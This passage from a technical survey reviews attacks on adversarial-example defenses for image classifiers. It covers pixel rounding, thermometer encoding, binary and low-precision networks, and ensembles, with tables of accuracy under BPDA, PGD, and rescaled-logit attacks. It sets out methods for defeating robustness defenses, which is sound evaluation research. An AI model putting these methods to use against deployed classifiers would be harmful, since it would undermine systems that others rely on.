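Hashemi and colleagues broke the adversarially trained thermometer network with an attack that requires neither its weights nor knowledge that it uses an encoding. The attacker can only submit images and read the logits. They made eight copies of the CIFAR-10 test set, added more random noise to each successive copy, and trained an ordinary network to reproduce the target's logits on these images. From the noisy copies, this substitute learns how the target's scores change around each image. They then ran a CW-style attack on the substitute and checked each candidate image on the target.

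With four substitutes, the attack succeeded on all of the first 100 images that the target had classified correctly, with an average $L_2$ perturbation of 2.79. With a single substitute, it succeeded on 96% to 99% of them, with averages of about 3.5. On an undefended MNIST network, noisy training reduced the perturbation from 3.10 to 1.57, compared with 1.25 for a white-box CW attack.

On CIFAR-10, a per-value budget of 8 limits a perturbation's L2 norm to 1.74, so many of these adversarial examples must exceed it. The attack proves that encoding didn't remove the adversarial examples, but the 30% from BPDA is the better estimate of accuracy within the budget.

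### How much room three-bit rounding leaves

A short calculation, which is not taken from these papers, helps to explain why rounding does so little for photographs. Three bits give eight levels, which lie $255/7 \approx 36.4$ apart on the 0–255 scale. With a budget of 8, an attacker can push a pixel value across a bucket edge if it lies within 8 of the edge on either side. If the values are evenly spread, this is true of

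$$\frac{2 \times 8}{36.4} \approx 44\%$$

of them, or about 1,350 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Each of these jumps by 36, and the attacker can't change the other 56% at all.

An attacker usually wants each value to move in a particular direction, and only half of the movable values can move that way. So 22% of the values move by one step of 36.4, which averages 8 per value, the same as without rounding. The step size cancels out, as it did for evenly spread activations, so rounding gives a linear unit no protection on average. Any protection has to come from pixels whose values avoid the bucket edges.

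### Codebooks that fit the data

In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked whether choosing the rounding levels to suit the data would help. They call the levels codewords and the set a codebook, and round each pixel to the nearest codeword. In their toy example, each image is a single pixel, with one class near 0.6 and the other near 1. The codebook {0, 1} sends both classes to 1, making them indistinguishable, while codewords at 0.6 and 1 would keep them separate.

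A good codebook needs codewords far enough apart that a perturbation can't move a pixel from one to another (separability), and the rounded images must keep enough detail to classify (representativity). Chen and colleagues build codebooks by taking the most common pixel value in the training set as a codeword, removing every pixel within a distance $r$ of it, and repeating until they have $k$ codewords. For colour images, each codeword is a full colour.

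They first tested plain, evenly spaced rounding on five datasets. They attacked it with BPDA, using a weighted average of the codewords as the smooth stand-in for rounding. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and GTSRB contains pictures of German traffic signs. Each cell gives the accuracy without and then with rounding, for networks that had not been retrained on rounded images. The two MNIST budgets are on the 0–1 scale.

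| Dataset and budget | Training | Levels | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 2 | 99.17% → 98.76% | 0.00% → 75.39% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 2 | 98.40% → 98.18% | 92.72% → 97.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 2 | 91.18% → 77.18% | 0.00% → 38.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 2 | 86.26% → 82.68% | 71.53% → 66.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Ordinary | 8 | 95.01% → 83.66% | 4.20% → 9.12% |
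| CIFAR-10, 8 | Adversarial | 8 | 87.25% → 86.51% | 45.50% → 46.80% |
| GTSRB, 8 | Ordinary | 8 | 97.35% → 95.06% | 7.83% → 18.28% |
| GTSRB, 8 | Adversarial | 8 | 94.11% → 93.08% | 74.34% → 74.46% |
| ImageNet, 1 | Ordinary | 8 | 94.50% → 88.10% | 27.50% → 30.80% |
| ImageNet, 4 | Adversarial | 8 | 96.40% → 94.00% | 5.20% → 12.90% |

Rounding clearly helps on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, it raises an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by about one percentage point or less, a gain so small that a slightly weaker attack could explain it. The ImageNet network with ordinary training was tested only against a one-step attack, so its 30.80% accuracy is a loose upper bound on its accuracy under stronger attacks.

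Codebooks fitted to the data did about as well as evenly spaced levels. With 300 colours, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46.90% accuracy under attack. On Fashion-MNIST, however, choosing codewords with k-medoids, a standard clustering method, raised accuracy under attack from 38.07% to 48.44% for ordinary training and from 66.52% to 73.63% for adversarial training.

The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is clearest when Chen and colleagues retrain ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on rounded images. With 32 levels, the network had 94.81% clean accuracy and 6.10% accuracy under an attack with a budget of 2. With 8 levels the figures were 92.27% and 28.13%, and with 2 levels they were 80.38% and 46.44%. Coarser rounding seems to add some robustness here, but clean accuracy drops steeply and the attack budget is only a quarter of the usual one.

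### When rounding provably works

Chen and colleagues prove that rounding works for an idealized kind of image. Its pixels are slightly noisy copies of a few true codewords that lie at least $\Gamma$ apart, and the noise is at most $\Gamma/8$. Suppose the codebook's codewords are within $\nu$ of the true ones, where $\nu$ is less than $\Gamma/16$. An attacker with a budget of $5\nu$ then can't move any pixel to the wrong codeword, because its distance from the right one is less than

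$$\frac{2\Gamma}{16} + \frac{5\Gamma}{16} + \frac{\Gamma}{16} = \frac{\Gamma}{2}.$$

The three terms are the noise, the attack and the error in the codebook. If black and white are 1 apart, this allows an attack budget of up to about 0.31. The network still has to tolerate small errors of size $\nu$ in the codewords, so rounding turns a network robust to $\nu$ into one robust to $5\nu$.

For real images, Chen and colleagues compute a certificate. If a pixel lies at distance $d$ from its nearest codeword, a perturbation of at most $\epsilon$ can only send it to codewords closer than $d + 2\epsilon$. With codewords at 0 and 1, a pixel of 0.3 always rounds to 0 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1, because the other codeword is 0.7 away and the limit is 0.5. When $\epsilon$ is 0.3, the limit is 0.9 and the pixel can round to either codeword. They list every rounded image that an attacker could produce and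 run the network on all of them. If every answer is correct, no perturbation of at most $\epsilon$ can cause an error.

The list doubles in length with each pixel that can go either way, so they gave up on an image when it exceeded a limit of between $2^{25}$ and $2^{30}$ versions. These are the results for all 10,000 MNIST test images:

| Budget | Certified | An error found | List too long |
|---|---|---|---|
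| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At a budget of 0.1, the 96.43% certificate beats the best earlier one they cite, 94.18%, which needed a much more complicated method. The calculation uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the result. At 0.3, the certificate covers only 4.31% of the images because the lists became too long, not because the network failed on the others. BPDA left 97.24% accuracy at that budget with the same kind of codebook on an adversarially trained network, so the true figure could lie anywhere between 4.31% and 97.24%.

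### Why photographs are different

Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Chen and colleagues calculate that in the median image an attacker can move only 47 of the 784 pixels to a different codeword. For CIFAR-10 with 300 colours, they put the median number of rounded images an attacker can produce at $300^{276}$. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colours. Chen and colleagues plotted them and found a dense band along the greys but no separate clusters.

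The count alone can't show that any of these images fools the network, so Chen and colleagues add an argument about the network itself. For almost every image, an ordinarily trained network misclassifies some other image very close to it. Keeping clean accuracy on varied photographs requires many closely spaced codewords. These give the attacker many rounded images to choose from, and the network very likely misclassifies at least one of them.

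This argument is heuristic and applies only if the underlying network is fragile. Adversarial training on the rounded images could in principle produce a network that classifies all of them correctly. In the experiments, a network trained this way reached nearly 100% accuracy under attack on the training images but no more than 50% on the test images.

Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to thermometer encoding, because it rounds pixels to levels before encoding them. The encoding does not change the kinds of neighbouring levels an attacker can reach.

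### A codebook for each image

Researchers have kept proposing rounding since then, for example in a 2025 defense for malware detectors that reduces bit depth. The most direct reply to Chen and colleagues is *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020), in which Feng, Feng and Prakash argue that a single photograph can have well-separated colours even if the whole dataset doesn't. A stop sign, for instance, is mostly red and white.

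They prove the point on an artificial version of MNIST, in which each digit has two grey values at least $w$ apart and the pair differs from image to image. Their rule rounds each pixel up or down depending on which side it falls of the midpoint between the image's darkest and brightest pixels. Suppose an image has the values 60 and 160, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 24. The dark pixels stay at or below 84, the bright ones stay at or above 136, and the midpoint stays between 86 and 134, so no pixel changes sides. The same holds for any perturbation below $w/4$. With a fixed codebook, some of these images have a grey value right at a bucket edge, and changing some pixels by 1 is enough to split a uniform area in two.

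For real photographs, Feng and colleagues blur each image, cluster its colours, and keep only colours at least three times the attack budget apart. The blur is stronger in smooth areas than near edges and is meant to stop an attacker from influencing which colours the method chooses. They adversarially train the network on the processed images. RESISC45 is a collection of aerial and satellite photographs, and Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet. The $L_\infty$ budget is 8, or 4 for Imagenette, and the $L_2$ budget is the $L_2$ norm of a perturbation that changes every value by that amount.

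| Dataset | Defense added to adversarial training | Clean images | PGD, $L_\infty$ | PGD, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 85.43% | 51.72% | 20.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed codebook | 84.73% | 52.91% | 26.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Codebook per image | 85.27% | 50.14% | 29.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | Codebook per image, blur | 84.52% | 51.97% | 38.46% |
| RESISC45 | None | 82.00% | 43.89% | 12.09% |
| RESISC45 | Fixed codebook | 81.89% | 46.27% | 16.36% |
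| RESISC45 | Codebook per image | 83.44% | 45.24% | 30.80% |
| RESISC45 | Codebook per image, blur | 88.24% | 53.33% | 52.44% |
| Imagenette | None | 93.58% | 75.97% | 65.50% |
| Imagenette | Fixed codebook | 93.45% | 78.70% | 70.83% |
| Imagenette | Codebook per image | 94.75% | 79.90% | 71.62% |
| Imagenette | Codebook per image, blur | 95.34% | 80.71% | 72.28% |

Under the $L_\infty$ budget, the adaptive codebook alone loses 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and gains 1.4 on RESISC45, where the blur accounts for most of the improvement. The gains are much larger under $L_2$, where an attacker can concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels and the method can undo isolated changes.

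Feng and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function as the approximation for rounding, and none of the alternatives they tried did better. As a check, they ran Square Attack, which makes random changes to an image and keeps those that raise the loss, for 1,000 iterations on 500 images per network. It did no notable extra damage to their own defense. On RESISC45, accuracy under $L_\infty$ was 50.6% with Square Attack and 53.33% with PGD.

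The fixed codebooks did worse in this check. Feng and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, trained on images rounded to two levels, kept 79.79% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 but only 1.6% under Square Attack. PGD with Chen and colleagues' smooth stand-in was therefore missing almost all of the network's adversarial examples. The corresponding Fashion-MNIST network fell from 47.63% to 7.2%. By contrast, an ordinary MNIST network never trained on rounded images kept 77.37% under PGD and 78.0% under Square Attack. With adversarial training, two-level rounding still helped on MNIST, but its lead over the same network without rounding shrank from 6.4 points under PGD to 3.2 under Square Attack.

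## Do low-precision networks survive attacks with repaired gradients?

Binary networks with ordinary training do not survive attacks with repaired gradients. Gupta and Ajanthan multiplied the logits of such networks by a small constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, and PGD then fooled the networks on nearly every CIFAR-10 image. EMPIR, the mixed-precision ensemble, also failed against an attack that averaged the predictions of its three networks. Random switching between precisions is harder to judge, because only the researchers who proposed it seem to have attacked it with averaged gradients.

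### Binary networks that PGD could not fool

Gupta and Ajanthan trained two kinds of binary network on CIFAR-10. The first has binary weights but ordinary activations, and training gradually pushes its initially real-valued weights towards the two permitted values. The second has binary weights and activations, and they trained it with the straight-through estimator. They attacked both with PGD at a budget of 8, taking 20 steps of length 2. For the last column, they repeated the attack from 20 random starting points and counted an image as correct only if every run failed.

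| Network | Clean images | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% |

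The fully binary VGG-16 kept 78% accuracy without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had kept 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with the same perturbation budget. Running the attack from 20 starting points lowered the binary networks' accuracy by 7 to 19 percentage points, but neither this nor changing the step length brought it down to the level of the full-precision networks.

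The networks with binary weights alone are the bigger puzzle, because the attacker can compute their gradients exactly.

The results also vary too much between architectures for one-bit precision to explain them. Binarizing the activations as well as the weights lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 27% to 9%, but raised the VGG-16's from 47% to 78%. Fully binary versions of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 kept only 0.49% and 0.81%, respectively.

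### Which warning signs appear

Gupta and Ajanthan then ran three checks for gradient masking, and two of them suggested it. Giving PGD more steps did not make it more effective on the binary networks. Adversarial examples made with PGD on a full-precision network trained on the same data also fooled the binary networks more often than examples made with PGD on the binary networks.

The third check showed nothing suspicious, since a larger budget did lower accuracy. They attribute the drop to PGD's random starting point. A larger budget allows a larger random jump before the first gradient step, which can presumably move an image to where the gradient is usable. That would also explain why restarts helped so much.

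They infer the type of masking by elimination. Binary networks can learn from scratch by gradient descent, so their gradients can't be useless, and nothing in the networks is random. That leaves vanishing or exploding gradients.

The argument is convincing for networks in which only the weights are binary. It is weaker when the activations are binary, because the attacker then depends on the straight-through estimator, and hard thresholds are a standard cause of shattered gradients. A gradient estimate good enough to lower the training loss over many thousands of steps may still be a poor guide for an attack on one image. Repairing the vanishing gradient and measuring how much robustness remains would test this.

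### The two factors of the gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = \psi\, J, \qquad \psi = p - y.$$

Here $p$ is the list of class probabilities, and $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Gupta and Ajanthan call $\psi$ the error signal. The Jacobian $J$ holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel value, so for CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. If either $\psi$ or $J$ is close to zero, so is the gradient.

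An attacker only needs to attack images that the network classifies correctly. If the network is very confident about such an image, $p$ nearly equals $y$ and the error signal nearly vanishes. This is the saturation that Galloway and colleagues suspected in their plain binary networks, whose weights produce large logits.

The repair is to multiply all the logits by a positive constant $\beta$ before the softmax. With $\beta = 0.1$, logits of 30, 10 and −10 become 3, 1 and −1, and the network still predicts the first class. The order of the logits never changes, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

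After rescaling, the gradient is $\psi(\beta)\,\beta J$, so the constant $\beta$ affects both the error signal $\psi(\beta)$ and the factor $\beta J$. If $\beta$ is 0, all classes get the same probability and the error signal is at its largest, but $\beta J$ is zero. If $\beta$ is very large, the probabilities saturate and the error signal is zero. A useful constant lies between these extremes.

Writing out the product shows that the constant also affects the direction of the attack. If $k$ is the correct class and $J_i$ is the row of the Jacobian for class $i$, then

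$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = \beta \sum_{i \neq k} p_i(\beta)\,(J_i - J_k).$$

Each term is the direction that raises class $i$ relative to the correct class, weighted by the probability of class $i$. Suppose two wrong classes have logits 20 and 30 below that of the correct class. Without rescaling, the closer class gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much weight, so the other barely affects the gradient even if it would be easier to reach. Rescaling the logits by $\beta = 0.1$ shrinks the gaps to 2 and 3, so the closer class gets only about 2.7 times as much weight.

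### Two rules for choosing the constant

Gupta and Ajanthan's first rule sets $\beta$ to 1 divided by the average singular value of the Jacobian, estimated from 100 random test images. The singular values are the factors by which the Jacobian stretches or shrinks a signal on its way back to the pixels, and research on training deep networks suggests that signals travel well when these factors are close to 1. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights the average was 35.3, so $\beta$ starts at about 0.028. For the full-precision ResNet-18 the average was 8.09.

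The softmax may still be saturated after that, so the rule also requires the probability of the correct class to stay at least $\rho$ below 1. A bound on the constant that guarantees this follows from the worst case. Let $\gamma$ be the difference between the largest and the smallest logit, and suppose all $d - 1$ wrong classes sit at the bottom. The probability of the correct class is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + (d-1)\,e^{-\beta\gamma}},$$

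and it is below $1 - \rho$ whenever

$$\beta < \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

Wrong classes with higher logits only lower the winner's probability further, so the guarantee holds in general.

For ten classes, a logit range of 40 and their threshold of $\rho = 0.01$, the fraction is $9 \times 0.99 / 0.01 = 891$. Dividing its natural logarithm, 6.79, by 40 gives a limit of about 0.17 for the scaling constant. Without rescaling, the wrong classes in this worst case have a combined probability of about $4 \times 10^{-17}$. Even 64-bit arithmetic then rounds the winning class's probability to exactly 1, which makes its entry in the error signal 0. With a constant just below 0.17, that entry is about −0.01.

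The other rule needs no threshold. For each image, it chooses the constant $\beta$ that maximizes the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A large Hessian means that the gradient is sensitive to small changes in the image. The Hessian is zero at $\beta = 0$ and for very large $\beta$, so the search can't end at either extreme.

In a two-class example, which is not in their paper, the Hessian rule tends to keep the network fairly confident but well short of saturation. If the activations are ReLUs, the Jacobian is constant near almost every image, so the size of the Hessian is proportional to $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. This is largest when the gap between the two logits, after scaling by $\beta$, is about 2.4, which makes $p$ about 92%. For an unscaled gap of 40, the best $\beta$ is 0.06.

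Both rules take little computing time. On one graphics card, making an FGSM example took 0.015 seconds without rescaling, 0.016 with the Jacobian rule and 0.093 with the Hessian rule, which tries 100 constants. In a many-step attack, the Hessian rule chooses the constant once, before the first step.

### Accuracy after rescaling

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy before and after rescaling with the Jacobian rule. The budget is 8 for FGSM and $L_\infty$ PGD. For $L_2$ PGD it is 120 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.47 on the 0–1 scale.

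| Network | FGSM | PGD, $L_\infty$ | PGD, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Binary weights* | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 40.49% → 3.46% | 26.98% → 0.00% | 55.68% → 0.05% |
| VGG-16 | 57.55% → 4.00% | 47.32% → 0.00% | 56.66% → 0.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 57.62% → 6.44% | 43.14% → 0.00% | 59.11% → 0.11% |
| DenseNet-121 | 26.80% → 4.67% | 9.11% → 0.00% | 45.78% → 0.03% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 33.50% → 6.42% | 26.86% → 0.00% | 34.40% → 0.12% |
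| *Binary weights and activations* | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 40.84% → 19.46% | 8.57% → 0.03% | 25.24% → 2.33% |
| VGG-16 | 79.92% → 15.96% | 78.01% → 0.01% | 85.62% → 0.49% |
| ResNet-50 | 33.16% → 25.89% | 0.49% → 0.23% | 19.41% → 6.68% |
| DenseNet-121 | 37.20% → 23.89% | 0.81% → 0.10% | 48.37% → 3.72% |

At a budget of 8, none of these networks has a robust accuracy above 0.23%. The VGG-16's accuracy was 78% under PGD but 0.01% under the attack with repaired gradients. The Hessian rule gave almost the same results. The attacker needed only a better-scaled loss, with no extra steps or restarts.

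Binary activations appear to add some masking of their own, judging by the FGSM column. After rescaling, FGSM left 3% to 6% accuracy on networks with binary weights alone, about the same as the 6% to 10% it left on full-precision networks, but 16% to 26% on networks that also had binary activations. Apparently, one large step is less effective with the straight-through estimator than with an exact gradient, but an attack that takes 20 small steps can correct the estimator's errors.

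On CIFAR-100, Gupta and Ajanthan used a smaller perturbation budget of 4 and ten steps. Networks with binary weights kept between 1.44% and 25.71% accuracy under ordinary PGD, and the Jacobian rule cut this to between 0.57% and 2.45%. The ResNet-50, which had looked the most robust, fell from 25.71% to 2.33%. Full-precision networks kept at most 1.53% under ordinary PGD, so a difference of a percentage point or two remains in some cases. A longer attack might remove it.

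### Evidence that saturation was the cause

The repaired attack's success shows that adversarial examples exist, but it doesn't by itself prove that saturation was hiding them. A test that varied only $\rho$ gives stronger evidence. Gupta and Ajanthan set the constant for each image so that the predicted class's probability stayed at least $\rho$ below 1. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, accuracy under PGD was 9.61% at $\rho = 10^{-15}$, 0.04% at $\rho = 10^{-9}$, and 0.00% at every setting from $10^{-5}$ to 0.5. Reducing the softmax's saturation was enough to break the network, and the exact amount hardly mattered.

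A different repair gave a similar result. The difference of logits ratio, a loss designed for Auto-PGD (one of the attacks in AutoAttack), divides one difference between logits by another, so it is unchanged when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. PGD with this loss reduced accuracy to 0.00% on the ResNet-18 with binary weights and to 4.57% on the fully binary one. Auto-PGD was less reliable, leaving accuracy at 6.32% on the fully binary ResNet-18 and 8.23% on the VGG-16 with binary weights.

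PGD under $L_\infty$ uses only the sign of each of the 3,072 derivatives. If none of them is zero, the vector of signs has a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. Over 500 correctly classified images, the average length for the ResNet-18 with binary weights was 43.9, so some derivatives were zero. If the gradient vanishes for whole images at a time, about one image in five had no gradient for the attack to use. Rescaling restored the full length.

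In the fully binary ResNet-18, by contrast, PGD already had a direction for every pixel, yet it failed on 8.57% of the images until the logits were rescaled. The network's average singular value was also 1.11, close to the ideal of 1, and the Jacobian rule moved it further away, to 0.22. Rescaling must have helped by changing the gradient's direction, which spreads the attack over more of the wrong classes, or because the derivatives were nonzero but inaccurate. "Vanishing gradients" therefore only loosely describes the problem in this network.

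The size of the error signal does not distinguish the networks either. Its average length was 0.0062 with binary weights and 0.0091 at full precision, and PGD fooled the full-precision network on every image. The number of images with a completely saturated softmax seems to be what matters, and it can't be read from an average.

### Networks that needed no repair

Full binarization makes ImageNet networks inaccurate, so engineers usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add multipliers to each layer. For these partly binary networks, however, Gupta and Ajanthan report that ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks succeeded every time and that rescaling made no difference, though they give no figures.

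This fits what Galloway and colleagues had found on MNIST, where one learned multiplier removed a binary network's advantage under FGSM. Both results suggest that a binary network's apparent robustness depended on the size of its logits, and that one-bit weights mattered only because they made the logits large.

Rescaling the logits by too small a constant can also hide adversarial examples. CLEVER uses the size of gradients to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so masking can mislead it too. For the fully binary ResNet-18, it estimated a distance of 0.72 without rescaling, 0.31 with the Jacobian rule, and 3.16 with an arbitrary constant of 0.01. A tester who guesses the constant could therefore conclude that the network is more robust than it first appeared.

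Gupta and Ajanthan expect their attack to work on networks quantized to more than one bit, but they tested only binary ones. They also note that rescaling can't help in directions where the Jacobian has a singular value of zero.

Rescaling does not repair every saturated softmax either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a full-precision defense whose largest logit was near 0 and whose other logits were near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. The defense classified each image by the nearest of ten target points, and an attack that moved images directly towards those points reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. If rescaling fails on a low-bit network, the tester should try another loss before calling the network robust.

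### Averaging over random weights

An attacker can apply expectation over transformation to Galloway and colleagues' stochastic binary network by averaging the gradient over several draws of the weights. For a weight with an underlying value of 0.5, the majority of ten draws has the wrong sign about 2% of the time, and the draws cancel out another 6% of the time. Weights with underlying values near zero need far more draws. For a value of 0.1, it takes about 400 draws to reduce the noise to half the value. But these weights also contribute little to the averaged gradient.

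Accuracy under attack can depend on how the attacker averages over a defense's randomness. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defense that mixes each image with randomly chosen other images and averages the network's predictions over the mixtures. Its developers had attacked it by running PGD several times and averaging the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues differentiated through the whole mixing procedure at every PGD step, with fresh random images each time. This left 43.9% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defense. They advise averaging the gradients within each step, because averaging several failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one.

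Some random defenses don't even require that. Later research co-authored by Papernot found that most defenses that randomly transform the image have too little randomness to withstand standard PGD. One reason may be that PGD takes many small steps, each with a new random draw, so errors from individual draws partly cancel.

Galloway and colleagues used neither kind of averaging, and nobody seems to have tried either on their network since. Averaging over random weights in a single layer is probably no harder than averaging over random images, but that is an inference from other defenses.

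### How Tramèr and colleagues broke EMPIR

EMPIR combines its networks by majority vote, which has no gradient. On CIFAR-10, it used one full-precision network, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2 bits for both. Tramèr and colleagues found in the code that Sen and colleagues had already used a BPDA-style approximation to pass gradients through the rounding, so Tramèr's team expected gradient descent on the whole ensemble to be enough to break the defense.

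Their attack averaged the three networks' probabilities for each class,

$$\hat{f}(x)_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(f_1(x)_i + f_2(x)_i + f_3(x)_i\right),$$

and ran 100 steps of PGD on the ordinary loss for this average. With a budget of 0.031, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 1.5%. Sen and colleagues had reported 13.55% after 40 steps with a budget of 0.1, so the new attack did more damage with less than a third of the budget.

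The average probability can also disagree with the vote. Suppose there are only two classes, and two networks give the correct class a probability of 0.45 while the third gives it 0.99. The vote is two to one for the wrong class, so the attack has succeeded, but the average probability of the correct class is 0.63, so the loss treats the image as correctly classified. Tramèr and colleagues knew about this flaw and had planned to design a better loss if the simple one failed, but it didn't.

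They don't explain why Sen and colleagues' own attack was so much weaker. The two attacks used different numbers of steps, and Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients only over the networks that had voted for the winning class. A network that the attack has already fooled then drops out of the calculation, so later steps can undo that success. Averaging over all three networks keeps each one in the calculation at every step.

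The result is strong evidence against EMPIR's CIFAR-10 ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the MNIST or ImageNet ensembles. They also did not attack the three networks separately, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the low-precision ones were harder to fool. Two full-precision ensembles in the same study fared no better. The accuracy of one fell from 57% to under 5%, and that of the other fell from 48% to 0% with a budget of only 0.01.

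### Random precision

Unlike a saturated softmax, random switching between precisions could in principle add real robustness. Let $c_k(x + \delta)$ be 1 if the network at precision $k$ classifies the perturbed image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For $K$ equally likely precisions,

$$\min_\delta \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \min_\delta\, c_k(x+\delta).$$

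The left side is the accuracy of random switching under the attacker's best single perturbation. The right side is the average accuracy when the attacker can choose a separate perturbation for each precision. Suppose one perturbation fools the 4-bit version, another fools the 8-bit version, and none fools both. Attacked on its own, each version gets the image wrong, but random switching between them gets it right half the time.

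The defense works to the extent that no single perturbation fools most of the precisions. *Double-Win Quant* reports that attacks transfer poorly between precisions, but this does not rule out a single perturbation that fools most of them.

*2-in-1 Accelerator*, which shares authors with *Double-Win Quant*, introduces E-PGD, an attack that averages gradients over all the precisions to search for a perturbation that works at every one. Accuracy under E-PGD was 60.14% with random switching and 51.17% without it. This nine-point gain against an attack designed for the defense is much better evidence of robustness than poor transfer between precisions. The paper also tests the defense with AutoAttack, but AutoAttack's components don't search for a perturbation that works at every precision.

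The 60.14% is still an upper bound from an attack designed by the defense's own developers. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, and the developers of almost all of them had run adaptive attacks, but none of those evaluations had been strong enough. Sen and colleagues had also averaged gradients over EMPIR's networks. An independent attack on random switching would probably start with more steps, restarts and several losses, and check whether rescaling the logits at each precision makes the averaged gradient more useful. Otherwise, precisions with very large logits or saturated probabilities could dominate the average or drop out of it.

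The choice of precisions should also matter. In tests on networks that decode brain signals, adversarial examples transferred almost perfectly from the full-precision version to the 8-bit version. Switching between such similar versions would add almost no robustness, so the gain has to come from coarser versions, which tend to be less accurate on clean inputs.

Pizarro, Narasimhan and Fischer (2026) extend the idea to speech recognition in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*. They observe that attacks on a speech model are less likely to succeed when the precision changes at inference, and they propose choosing the precision at random. They also propose detecting attacks by comparing the model's outputs at different precisions, much as feature squeezing compares predictions before and after rounding.

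An earlier speech-recognition detector worked on a similar principle and failed. It compared the transcription of the first part of a recording with the matching part of the full transcription, and treated a large difference as a sign of an attack. Tramèr and colleagues optimized the perturbation so that both transcriptions matched the attacker's chosen text. They succeeded every time, and the typical perturbation grew only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 sound levels. An attacker could try the same against a precision-based detector by searching for a recording that produces the same false transcription at every precision.

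## What attacks without the target's gradients find

An attacker can also attack a quantized network without using its gradients, for instance by reusing adversarial examples made for another network or by altering the image and watching how the scores change. Such attacks have exposed several cases of false robustness. But when Gupta and Ajanthan ran them on fully binary networks, the attacks found fewer adversarial examples than PGD with rescaled logits did, so they can overstate robustness too.

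### Transferred examples and tanh activations

Rakin and colleagues reported large gains under PGD for activations that pass through a tanh function before rounding. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2-bit activations on CIFAR-10. In the same comparison, a ReLU6-quantized ResNet-18 did slightly worse than a full-precision one. The transferred examples came from a separate VGG-16, also adversarially trained.

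| Activations | Clean images | PGD, white-box | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2 bits, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |

On the full-precision network, the white-box attack does more damage than the attack without the target's gradients, as is normal. On the tanh network it does less, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. The tanh network's robust accuracy is at most 61.57%.

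Lin and colleagues blame the tanh function. The straight-through estimator skips the rounding step, but the gradient still passes through the tanh, whose slope is $1 - \tanh^2(x)$. The slope is 1 at $x = 0$, about 0.01 at $x = 3$ and about 0.0002 at $x = 5$. Activations far from zero therefore pass almost no gradient back to the attacker, and the small factors multiply from layer to layer. As a control, Lin and colleagues trained a network with ReLU6, whose slope is 1 between 0 and 6. The white-box attack on that network was stronger than the transferred one, as expected.

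The re-test shows that the 71% was too high but gives less information about how robust the tanh network is. The tanh network's upper bound of 61.57% is still above the full-precision network's 50.51%, and the transferred examples separate the two networks by only 4 points, about 2 of which may be due to the difference in clean accuracy. A white-box attack with a better substitute for the tanh would give a tighter bound.

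### Networks with one to four bits

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, by Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, has the broadest comparison of attacks. They quantized weights and activations and added two gradient-free attacks, SPSA and ZOO, to FGSM, BIM and CW. SPSA estimates the gradient by changing all the pixels at once, and ZOO estimates it by changing one pixel value at a time. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. BIM and SPSA had a budget of 0.03, about 8 on the 0–255 scale. ZOO, like CW, has no budget.

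| Weights and activations | Clean images | BIM | BIM, transferred from full precision | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 89% | 7% | – | 0% | 0% |
| 4 bits | 88% | 6% | 26% | 0% | 73% |
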